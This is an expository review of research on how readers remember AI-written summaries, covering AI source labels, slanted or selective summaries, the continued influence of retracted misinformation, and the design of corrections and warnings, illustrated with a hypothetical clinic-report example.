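Readers may fail to remember that a text was labeled as AI-written because they never noticed the label. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition. For about half, a note directly below the text attributed it to ChatGPT. Only 41.5% of this group later identified AI as the source. Participants rated the text and drafted a message to a friend before answering the question about its source, so some may have noticed the note and forgotten it within minutes.

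A sleeper effect also requires the label to reduce belief at first, so that belief can later recover. König and colleagues found that the note did not change how trustworthy people thought the text was. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for AI-written arguments about public policies, such as paying college athletes. People were told that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written the argument, or saw no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that the arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points whatever the label, although most people believed the labels. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading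 article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

An AI label can make a false claim more believable. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which AI labels made accurate information less credible to people but often made misinformation more credible. But Metzger and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted work less when they thought AI had produced it, so whether a label raises doubts seems to depend on the material and the setting.

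If a label does raise doubts about a summary, research on persuasion suggests that those doubts are most likely to fade when someone reads the summary closely and sees the label afterwards. This could happen to a manager who reads a summary carefully because it affects her budget, then reaches a line at the bottom saying that AI can make mistakes. Doubts raised by a label at the top would be less likely to fade. But this is an inference from experiments on attitudes and beliefs, most of which predate language models. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* makes a similar inference from a study of sensational health headlines, suggesting that people might forget a warning label and remember the false claim. A direct test would measure belief in an AI-labelled summary straight away and again weeks later, but there seems to be no such experiment.

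Forgetting the label could still cause trouble even if the label had never lowered the manager's belief in the summary. She would be no more convinced in April than in March that the scheme worked, but she would no longer remember that she had yet to check this claim against the report.

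## Slanted and selective accounts that contain no false statement

If the manager checks the summary against the report, she will catch any false statements, but the summary can still have a slant. A slant is a shift in emphasis, selection or tone that changes the impression a text gives without stating anything false. Suppose the summary reads, "The scheme cut waiting times by a quarter at one clinic and by a third at another, and staff at both want to keep it." Every part of that sentence could be in the report, and it would still give her too high an opinion of the scheme, because it leaves out the three clinics where waits did not fall.

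Before people read AI summaries, psychologists studied two simpler cases: headlines that stress a minor point of an article and speakers who retell only part of what they know.

### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

A headline is a very short summary that people usually read before the text. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people factual news stories and opinion pieces with headlines that emphasised a secondary point instead of the main one. The researchers then tested what people remembered and what they concluded.

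One of the factual stories described two opposing trends in burglary. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers remembered the trend in the headline more easily than the opposite one. They still drew sound conclusions from the factual stories, because they noticed that the headline was misleading and allowed for it. Misleading headlines on the opinion pieces also affected readers' conclusions. A headline can therefore distort what readers remember even when they judge the article correctly. Those readers may judge it less well a month later, if they have to work out their conclusions again from the details they still remember.

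The second experiment used crime stories with a photograph of either the criminal or the victim. 5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015) reports that when the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, people rated the victim's face more negatively. When the headline was about the victim, they rated the criminal's face more positively. Readers did not fully correct their first impression, even though both the caption and the article made clear who was in the photograph.

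A misleading headline can still affect readers even when the article corrects it. One explanation is that people use a headline as a framework for what follows. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* calls this the advance organizer effect and gives it as a main reason the effects of a misleading headline can linger.

Slant is also hard to correct because there is no false statement to retract. If a summary wrongly claims that waits fell in all five clinics, a correction can give the right number. With the slanted summary, the error is in what the manager inferred, and other readers may have inferred something different or nothing. A useful correction would have to add the missing clinics and explain why they matter. Readers are also less likely to look for a correction, because slant, like a subtle error, is easy to miss.

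### Forgetting what a retelling leaves out

Research on memory suggests that omitting something from an account can make people more likely to forget it, rather than just failing to remind them of it. Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2010), in *Building consensus about the past*, describe a well-established effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. When people repeatedly recall some of the things they have learned, they remember those things better later but become worse at recalling related things they did not practise.

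Suppose someone studies ten facts about the clinics' waiting times and ten about their staffing, then repeatedly recalls five of the facts about waiting times. On a later test, they remember two of the other five facts about waiting times, but five of the ten about staffing. They practised neither group, so lack of practice can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is that searching for one fact about waiting times brings the others to mind, and the person has to suppress them to find the right one, which makes them harder to recall later. Facts about staffing don't interfere with the search, so they aren't suppressed.

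Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, found that the same thing can happen to people who only listen. Two people studied the same material, then one recalled part of it while the other listened. The first experiment used word pairs, the second used stories, and in the third the two people simply had a conversation. In all three, both speakers and listeners became more likely to forget related material the speaker had left out. Listeners presumably search their own memories as they follow along, and suppress the same competing details as the speaker. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* extended this research to memories of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which most participants had gone over many times.

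Selective retelling doesn't always cause forgetting. In experiments with individuals, recalling some material sometimes harmed and sometimes helped memory for the rest. Building on this work, Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, examined whether the effect on groups depends on how easily people can mentally return to the situation in which they learned the material. This matters for summaries because a manager who opens one weeks after reading the report may find it hard to do so.

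If the effect applies to AI summaries, the slanted clinic summary would make the manager more likely to forget the three clinics that saw no improvement, which matter most, than an unrelated chapter on staffing. This is because those three clinics are closely related to the two that improved. But the effect depends on people searching their memories, as a listener may do when checking a speaker's story about an event they both attended. Someone who skims a written summary may not do this.

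The memory experiments with AI summaries by Pataranutaporn and colleagues and by Sim, Eiger and Kohno did not test whether a summary that covers part of a topic makes people forget the rest. To test this, researchers could have people read a document and then a summary that covers half of one topic and none of another. If people later remembered fewer of the missing details on the half-covered topic than on the uncovered one, the summary would have caused some forgetting. If leaving out a detail weakens memory for it, the classic misinformation experiments that used omitted details as a neutral comparison made misleading details look less harmful than they are.

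### Attitudes, beliefs about a source and memories of it

Researchers have tested slanted AI summaries more often than false ones, but they have mostly measured attitudes. A manager's attitude is how favourably she views the scheme, which is separate from her belief about what the report says and her memory of reading it.

A change in one of these doesn't imply a change in the others. After reading the slanted summary, the manager might decide to support the scheme while still remembering that it failed in three clinics, because the two successes now seem more impressive. Or she might forget the three clinics and still oppose the scheme because of its cost. An experiment that finds only that a summary changed people's opinions within a few minutes doesn't show that they misremember a document, and most of these experiments had no separate document to misremember.

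### One-sided summaries of search results

The largest of these experiments tested summaries on search pages. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

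Everyone then rated the topic on six-point scales. The table shows how far people who saw a summary moved towards its side, compared with those who saw none.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to consume it | 0.15 (may be chance) | 0.35 points |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.34 points |

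The effects on attitudes were about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, so the two kinds of summary left people more than three-quarters of a point apart. Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries shifted all three outcomes, but the summaries of benefits clearly shifted only attitudes. The difference in strength between the two kinds was also small enough to be due to chance, so the results do not show that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

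A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle. The difference was 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though the difference for benefits could be due to chance. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy support. Moving summaries further down the page would therefore remove only part of their influence.

Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic, and on people who trusted AI more. They significantly changed attitudes only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. For summaries of harms, familiarity with the topic made little difference. Trust did not affect how much those summaries changed attitudes, but it did affect how much they changed intentions and policy support. However, people rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so a summary could have changed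 how much they felt they knew.

Everything in the summaries was already on the page, and people spent about as long on the page with or without one. This suggests that selection and prominence changed their opinions, although repetition may have helped, since people who read both the summary and the results saw one side's points twice. The experiment isn't a pure test of slant, because some of the search results contained false claims and the summaries repeated some of them. Xu and colleagues corrected the false claims afterwards.

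The typical participant finished the study in under five minutes, and Xu and colleagues did not ask participants what the search results had said. The attitude scores therefore cannot show whether people remembered most of the results as supporting raw milk, or remembered an even split and found the benefits more convincing.

### Product reviews

Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to take a side. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text without such an instruction. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a difference between the two labels as a change of framing.

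By this measure, the summaries changed the framing in 21.9% of cases on average. For product reviews, three of the models did so about 15% of the time and the fourth, the small model Phi-3-mini, 34.5% of the time. Most changes were to or from neutral. Summaries that turned a positive review negative, or a negative one positive, made up less than 3% of the total for three of the models and 4% for Phi-3-mini. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to tone down praise. Telling a model not to alter the sentiment of the text made almost no difference.

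Some of these changes may not be distortions. In one review, a customer praised a tablet's apps and wallpapers, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying they were disappointed and would return it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counted as a change of framing. But the summary included both the praise and the decision to return the tablet, and many people would call the original negative too.

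The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* added an experiment with human readers. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product 52.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who read positive summaries. The paper's abstract states that people were 32% more likely to buy the product after reading a summary. That figure seems to be the gap in percentage points, which is about 31. In relative terms, people were 60% more likely to say they would buy.

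This is a very large effect for a change of tone, and we would not expect it from the earlier audit. If models mostly turn positive reviews into neutral ones, people should be less keen to buy after reading the summaries. One possible reason is that the researchers chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions for this experiment, so readers did not see a typical sample. The final version also tested six models instead of four, and Live Science gives its rate of framing changes as 26.5%. A summary could also make a product more attractive without changing the review's label, for example by dropping a small complaint from a positive review.

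The 83.7% is therefore not a good estimate of how a typical summary on a shopping site affects customers, who are spending real money and can read several reviews. The reported results also cover only whether people would buy the product, not what they remembered. Someone who wanted to buy it after reading a summary might have had a false belief about the reviewer's opinion, but the results don't show this either way.

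### Summaries that make a lopsided discussion look balanced

Summaries of online discussions can change what people believe about those discussions. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated discussion threads about political topics. Some saw an AI-written description of the main arguments, and some saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the study, the commenters held strong, one-sided opinions for or against the topic, and people saw the summary before the comments.

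The written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, so people's opinions changed less. The percentages, by contrast, made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did.

A true summary could create a false impression of balance. Suppose that nine commenters support a new cycle lane and one opposes it. A model might write that some people welcome the lane for safety reasons while others worry about parking. This represents both views accurately, but a reader can't tell that only one person holds the second view. A summary of the clinic report could create a similar impression by giving one sentence each to a finding from all five clinics and a complaint from one receptionist.

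We can't conclude that the people who read the written summaries had the worse opinions. If a crowd is wrong, a summary that makes it look evenly divided may keep people from following it. The written summaries still gave readers a false belief about the discussion. Govers and colleagues therefore come closer than the search and product-review studies to measuring what people think a source contains, though a misperception soon after reading may not last. Summaries may also help people. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media environments in which AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments.

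### Political slant that nobody asked for

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of web browsers with built-in AI, mainly found that AI summaries of news often reduce political slant. When the browsers added a slant to a neutral article, it usually matched the politics of the outlet. Of the neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Of those from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. The browsers may have responded to the outlet's name, but the articles may also have differed in ways that the "neutral" label did not capture.

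The direction of the slant also varied by topic. Neutral articles about gender and diversity received left-leaning summaries 14% of the time and right-leaning ones 3% of the time. For abortion, the figures were 10% and 4%. On both topics, the browsers also wrote neutral summaries of right-leaning articles more often than of left-leaning articles (36% compared with 29% for abortion).

A neutral summary of a partisan article about abortion policy may give readers a fairer picture of the issue but a less accurate picture of the article. Someone who read only the summary could later remember the article as even-handed. Whether the summary is an improvement depends on whether the reader wanted to learn about abortion policy or about what the newspaper had published.

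Other AI products slant the other way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examined "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok. The study found a pro-life slant in the feature's explanations of posts about abortion and traced it to specific design choices. A slant found in one company's summaries therefore can't be assumed in another's.

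An unrequested slant can also shift opinions slightly. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured opinions in what appears to be the second experiment by Karell and colleagues. In that experiment, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike and the student protests. One group read text from Wikipedia, and another read GPT-4o summaries written without political instructions. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each text, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

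| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| AI, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. The result for summaries generated without political instructions is less secure, because it was significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The effect may have been too small to detect in these smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that they showed no effect. Differences in style could also have contributed to the result, because the AI texts were easier to read than Wikipedia's, and a clearer account of a strike might make readers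 more sympathetic to the strikers.

Shu and colleagues chose events that few Americans know much about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the effects were modest and that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced none. This is consistent with the search experiment, in which summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. Karell also suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, which a study of a single session can't show.

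The liberal and conservative summaries pushed opinions in opposite directions, but readers of both scored higher than Wikipedia readers on Karell and colleagues' factual questions. Readers of the conservative summaries did slightly better than the other two AI groups.

But these questions could not have detected the kind of loss that a slanted summary is most likely to cause. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose questions that people could answer from any of the four texts. If the conservative summary left out a fact that supported the student protesters, no question would have covered it, and a reader who never learned it could still have got a perfect score.

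## Why corrected falsehoods continue to influence people

Unlike a slant, a false statement can be retracted, but a retraction only partly removes its influence. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and often study it with a story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used a story about a warehouse fire in a 1988 study. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan then built a series of experiments on it, and their 1994 article became the model for much of the research that followed. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an early version in which 64 students read 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. The fifth message mentioned reports of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some students read in the next message that the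 closet had been empty, while others did not learn this until near the end. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

After ten minutes on another task, the students answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Anyone who blamed burning paint was using the retracted claim. Students who had read the early correction gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for those who had read the late correction and 1.3 for the control group. Yet when the researchers asked about corrections, everyone in the late group and 91% of the early group recalled that the closet had been empty.

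Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested whether offering another cause makes a correction more effective. Some of their 81 students read that the closet had been empty and that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

| What students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
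|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone made almost no difference. Students who were also given another cause gave far fewer answers that fitted paint and gas, almost as few as people who had never read about them. The latter group scored above zero because answers blaming carelessness also counted. But students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them about as often whichever correction they received.

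Asking people directly about a corrected falsehood can fail to reveal its influence. In another experiment in the same paper, 64.5% of all the students referred to the paint or gas at least once as if it had been there, but only 13.1% named it when asked outright what was responsible for the fire. Similarly, a manager asked how many clinics improved might correctly answer "two", but still budget for shorter waits at every clinic.

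### How much influence remains

Retractions usually work better than they did in the 1993 experiment. In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave the story to 116 students. Those who read no correction gave an average of 4.05 answers based on the paint and gas, those who read a plain retraction gave 2.16, and those who never read the claim gave 0.70. The retraction therefore removed a little over half of the claim's influence.

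*I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports a close replication of the 1994 study, in which 44 French speakers divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the retracted claim gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on it. The control group gave 15.8, about what an even split would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 of the original experiment. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

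Laurent and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that the influence false information retains after a correction is generally small but varies with the circumstances. Walter and Murphy (2018) found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false information.

The warehouse story may exaggerate how much corrected falsehoods continue to influence people. Its other messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas explain much better than stationery does, so a student could reasonably suspect that the correction is wrong. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, made the other details more neutral and presented the story to 365 people as a series of tweets. People who read no correction referred to the false claim about three times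 as often as people who read one. Even so, in each corrected group, 23% to 28% of people recalled the correction and used the claim at least once.

A second experiment compared the fire with a van crash first blamed on a drunk driver. In the groups that read a corrected fire story, 50% to 81% of people recalled the correction but still used the retracted claim, compared with 18% to 25% in the crash groups. Each group had only about 20 people, but the gap is wide enough that any single percentage for continued influence would be misleading. This version of the fire story listed flammable substances among the usual causes of industrial fires, which may have made the retracted claim more plausible.

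### Why a correction may not be enough

One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, the reader no longer knows why there were explosions, and may prefer an account with a discredited cause to one with no cause at all. The arson result supports this, as does a version of the story in which a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. When asked, 80% of the students who read that version remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas in the warehouse, compared with 3.40 from students who had read that the materials were in the closet and then that they weren't. This suggests that a claim must help explain the event, and not just be remembered, to have this influence.

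This may be why researchers disagree about whether retracted accusations continue to affect what people think of someone. *Did he or didn't he* suggests that an accusation may need to fit with other information about the person to have this effect, whereas many experiments present a list of unrelated facts.

Another explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but only the claim comes to mind when they need an answer, because it comes automatically and recalling the correction takes effort. The high recall of corrections in the warehouse experiments doesn't rule this out, because the researchers asked about corrections directly, after the other questions. Hovland and Weiss explained the sleeper effect in a similar way.

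If this explanation is right, corrections should weaken as people forget them, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky showed people common myths and true claims, then told them which were which. Poynter (2017) reports that belief in the myths fell sharply and then recovered a little over time, more so among people over 65. Confirming a true claim had a longer-lasting effect than retracting a myth.

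Another possible reason is that people never connect the correction with the claim it replaces. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* with 74 students and 12 pairs of short news articles. The first article in each pair gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. In some pairs, the second article gave a different cause, such as lightning, without referring to the first article. In others, it also reminded readers that the earlier report had blamed arson and said that the authorities had ruled this out. In the rest, it offered no correction. An inference score from 0 to 1 measured how much the students relied on the original cause, with higher scores indicating more reliance.

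| Second article | Recalled that the cause had changed | Inference score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.70 |
| New cause only | 32% | 0.55 |
| New cause and a reminder of the old one | 53% | 0.49 |

The reminder helped people remember the change and made them rely on the old cause a little less. However, failing to connect the correction with the claim can't be the whole explanation. In the 1992 experiment, a correction immediately after the claim, where the connection was easiest to make, worked no better than one several messages later. Wong and colleagues also found that people with more working memory, who should be better at holding both versions in mind, did not rely on the old cause significantly less. Their memory tests were not very reliable, though, so they could have missed a relationship.

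Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, examined whether corrections start to fail when people read them or when they later have to use them. They had 435 people read a news report in which a waterworks shuts down, a company is blamed for dumping chemicals, and a later statement clears it. Both the accusation and the retraction came from either a journalist or a blogger. Some people learned who the source was just before each statement and others only after it.

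People relied less on the accusation when they knew beforehand that the retraction came from a journalist rather than a blogger. Learning this only afterwards made no difference, even though they learned it before the final questions. If the accusation's influence depended only on what people recall when answering, the late information should have helped too. The result suggests that much of the influence arises during reading, when people fail to revise their understanding of the event. It doesn't show whether they fail because the retraction leaves a gap in that understanding or because they don't connect the retraction with the accusation. Recall at the time of answering may still matter, because the retraction's source also had an effect that Hey and colleagues' measure of people's understanding could not account for.

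### What became of the backfire effect

For some years, psychologists worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) warned that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar, and that people may take familiarity as a sign of truth. They advised writers to emphasise the facts and avoid repeating the myth. Under this advice, a correction to the clinic summary would give the result for each clinic without mentioning the earlier claim.

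Later evidence has mostly gone against that advice. Poynter reports that Swire and colleagues found no backfire effect. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the reminder made people more likely to recall the original cause (65% compared with 53%) but less likely to rely on it. Kemp (2024) cites one study that found a backfire effect and another that did not, and notes that the effect of reminders depends on the study's design and material. The benefit may not last. *Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory*, which reports two experiments with 96 people each, limits its conclusion to the short term.

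### Writing a correction that works

There is good evidence for correcting a false claim by replacing it with a specific fact, reasonably good evidence for naming the claim, and much weaker evidence for explaining how the mistake arose. Bush and colleagues thought an explanation would help because people assume that nobody mentions something without a reason. Someone who reads about paint in a closet and then reads that there was none may look for a way to make both statements true. Some students in their study did this, for instance by suggesting that somebody had put the gas back before the fire.

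| What the later message said about the closet | Average answers based on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| An expected delivery never came because of a truckers' strike | 1.74 |
| It held coffee and soda | 1.85 |
| It was empty | 2.16 |
| It was empty, and nobody had ever stored paint or gas on the premises | 3.16 |

Bush and colleagues concluded that explanations make corrections more effective, but they compared the two explanations with the two denials combined, and the emphatic denial accounts for most of the difference. The explanations beat the plain denial by only 0.3 to 0.4 answers. The emphatic denial did worse than the plain one, though that difference could be due to chance. Connor Desai and Reimers then tested corrections that explicitly blamed the falsehood on either an honest mistake or a lie. In both experiments, these worked no better than a correction that gave no reason.

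A correction for readers of the clinic summary might read:

> The evaluation team has corrected the AI summary of the clinic report. The earlier version said that the scheme cut waiting times. Waiting times fell in only two of the five clinics. The AI had left out the number of clinics.

The notice opens with the evaluation team because Hey and colleagues found that a credible source helps only if people know about it before they read the retraction. It then repeats the old claim so that readers can connect it to the corrected version. The third sentence says what happened in all five clinics, since readers told only that the old claim was "too broad" would have to guess. The last sentence probably won't reduce anyone's reliance on the claim, but it tells readers what kind of error to look for in other summaries.

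The notice may still leave something unexplained. Suppose the manager had assumed that the authority was planning to extend the scheme because it worked. Once she learns that it mostly didn't, she can no longer explain the planned extension, and may slip back into thinking that the scheme worked. If the real reason is that the authority wants to find out why the clinics differed, the notice should include that reason.

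### Warnings about AI-made material

The closest AI evidence comes from deepfakes, which are realistic videos of people doing or saying things they never did or said. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed viewers deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. In the first two of their three experiments, the person was a fictional local politician talking in a bar, according to the supplementary information. A sizeable share of viewers relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty, even though they had been warned that it was fake. The experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

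Such a warning resembles a retraction that offers no alternative cause. Viewers learn that the confession never happened, but not what the politician actually did.

Other research on correcting deepfakes has had mixed results. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations. But in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), the correction seems to have worked. Homemade deepfakes gave some of the 443 participants false memories of political scandals, though not consistently more often than plain text did. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained afterwards what they had made up and found no measurable lasting change in beliefs or memories. People who invented a falsehood may be more convincing than an outside fact-checker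 because they can say exactly which parts are false.

Unlike a deepfake, a faulty AI summary is usually mostly true, so a general warning that an AI wrote it doesn't show readers which sentence to stop believing. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which people read an AI summary or a chatbot's answer, saw it retracted, and were then tested on whether they still relied on it. The nearest evidence concerns misleading articles that some readers believed an AI had written.

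Errors can also persist when language models write new articles from earlier AI-written ones. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that an error could stay just as specific even after later articles stopped endorsing it and only attributed it to someone. The study tested models, not readers, but it suggests that correcting one summary may leave other versions of the mistake in circulation.

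### When a new summary replaces the old one without notice

Suppose the manager reads on Monday that the scheme cut waiting times. On Tuesday somebody spots the error, and the system replaces the summary with one that includes the words "in two of the five clinics". The page doesn't show that it was changed. New readers will see an accurate summary, but the manager has received no correction. Unless she rereads the page, she is in the same position as the people in these experiments who read only the false claim.

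If she does go back, she will be much like the readers in Wong and colleagues' study who saw a new cause and no reminder. They relied on the old cause less than people who read no correction, but only about a third could say that the account had changed. The manager may well do worse, because "The scheme cut waiting times in two of the five clinics" sounds much like what she already believes, whereas the study's new cause, lightning, plainly contradicted arson. She may also skim a page she thinks she has read before.

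Most of the benefit in that experiment came from reading the new fact, which lowered the inference score by 0.15. The reminder lowered it by another 0.06. Publishers should therefore focus first on reaching the people who saw the faulty version. If 100 people read it and ten happen to open the page again, silently replacing the text lowers their combined score by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. If the publisher instead sends all 100 a notice that names the error, and 60 read it, the score falls by 60 × 0.21 = 12.6. The numbers of readers are made up, and the real effect for a summary could be larger or smaller, but a notice would do less good than a silent change only if very few people read it.

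Silent replacement can also make an accurate memory look false. If the manager tells a meeting that the summary reported shorter waits, without mentioning any limit, a colleague may open the page and tell her she has misremembered it. She remembers Monday's summary correctly, but she can't prove it unless somebody kept a copy.

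## Trials of warnings, source links and the order of reading

A publisher can correct a summary only after somebody has found the error, and some readers will never open the correction. Designers have tried to protect readers earlier by warning them, linking claims to the source document, or changing the summary's position or appearance. Psychologists have tested warnings for decades, mostly with films and other people's accounts of those films. The trials of links and layouts used AI text, but most measured speed, opinions or comprehension, and hardly any counted the false details people came to accept.

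### Warnings after a misleading account

In a typical warning experiment, people see an event and then read or hear an account that gets some details wrong. Just before the memory test, the researchers warn some of them that the account may contain mistakes. In a 2014 meta-analysis of such experiments, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found that a warning at this point cuts the misinformation effect roughly in half, according to Karanian and colleagues. As a hypothetical example, if people get 70% of details right without being misled and 50% after being misled, a warning would raise the 50% to about 60%.

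A warning like this contains no information about the event. Anyone who gets an answer right because of it must still have remembered the detail, or guessed it after ruling out the false one. Part of the misinformation effect therefore seems to come from people who could have answered correctly but relied on the account instead. A warning can't help people remember a detail they never took in. A manager who missed "two of the five clinics" could at best say she isn't sure, though that is still better than telling her colleagues that the scheme worked.

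Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, describe Blank and Launay's explanation based on how people understand the test, which is one of several. Researchers usually introduce the misleading account as an accurate description of the event, so people may assume that anything they learned from it is a correct answer. After a warning, they know to answer from the event alone. This explanation fits summaries well. If a colleague asks "Did the scheme work?" rather than what the report said, the manager has no reason to keep the summary out of her answer.

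Some warnings work especially well, such as "enlightenment", in which researchers reveal the real purpose of the study before the final test. The publisher of an AI summary can't copy this, because a publisher that knew which sentence was false would correct it.

A more general warning had much less effect in Smołka and Rubínová's own experiment. They analysed answers from 298 people in Poland, mostly young adults, who imagined they were undercover agents and watched four short videos of surveillance missions. The missions followed the same outline but differed in details such as the location. Participants then watched another agent's account of the first mission. Of the eight details tested, the account repeated two correctly and mentioned two only in general terms. It replaced two with details from the other videos and two with details that appeared in none of the videos.

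After seven minutes of anagrams, some participants read that people's reports can include mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission. They had to stay on that screen for at least ten seconds. The table shows the percentage of the false details in the account that people gave as answers.

| Memory test | From another video, no warning | From another video, warning | From no video, no warning | From no video, warning |
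|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Questions answered in own words | 11.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Choice of six answers | 17.0 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 15.5 |

Only the drop from 24.5% to 15.5% was clearly larger than chance would produce. On the other two tests, people reported so few false details that a warning couldn't have lowered the number much. Smołka and Rubínová had expected the warning to work better against details that appeared in none of the videos, since people could reject those by asking themselves whether they had seen them. The result fits that expectation, but a clear drop for only one kind of detail doesn't prove that the two drops differ. They also made enough comparisons that one might come out positive by chance.

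The warning did not significantly increase the number of correct answers on any of the tests, but the false account may not have reduced accuracy much in the first place. On the six-answer test, unwarned people were right 56% of the time about details that the account had replaced with something new, and 58.5% of the time about details it had mentioned only in general terms. When the account repeated details correctly, they were right 74.5% of the time. The false account seems mostly to have led people who would have been wrong anyway to choose one particular wrong answer, much as McCloskey and Zaragoza would have predicted.

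Outside the experiment, a manager who reads a similar clinic evaluation every quarter may find a false detail in the June summary familiar because it was true in March. Advising her to rely on her memory won't help much if she remembers the detail but has forgotten which report it came from.

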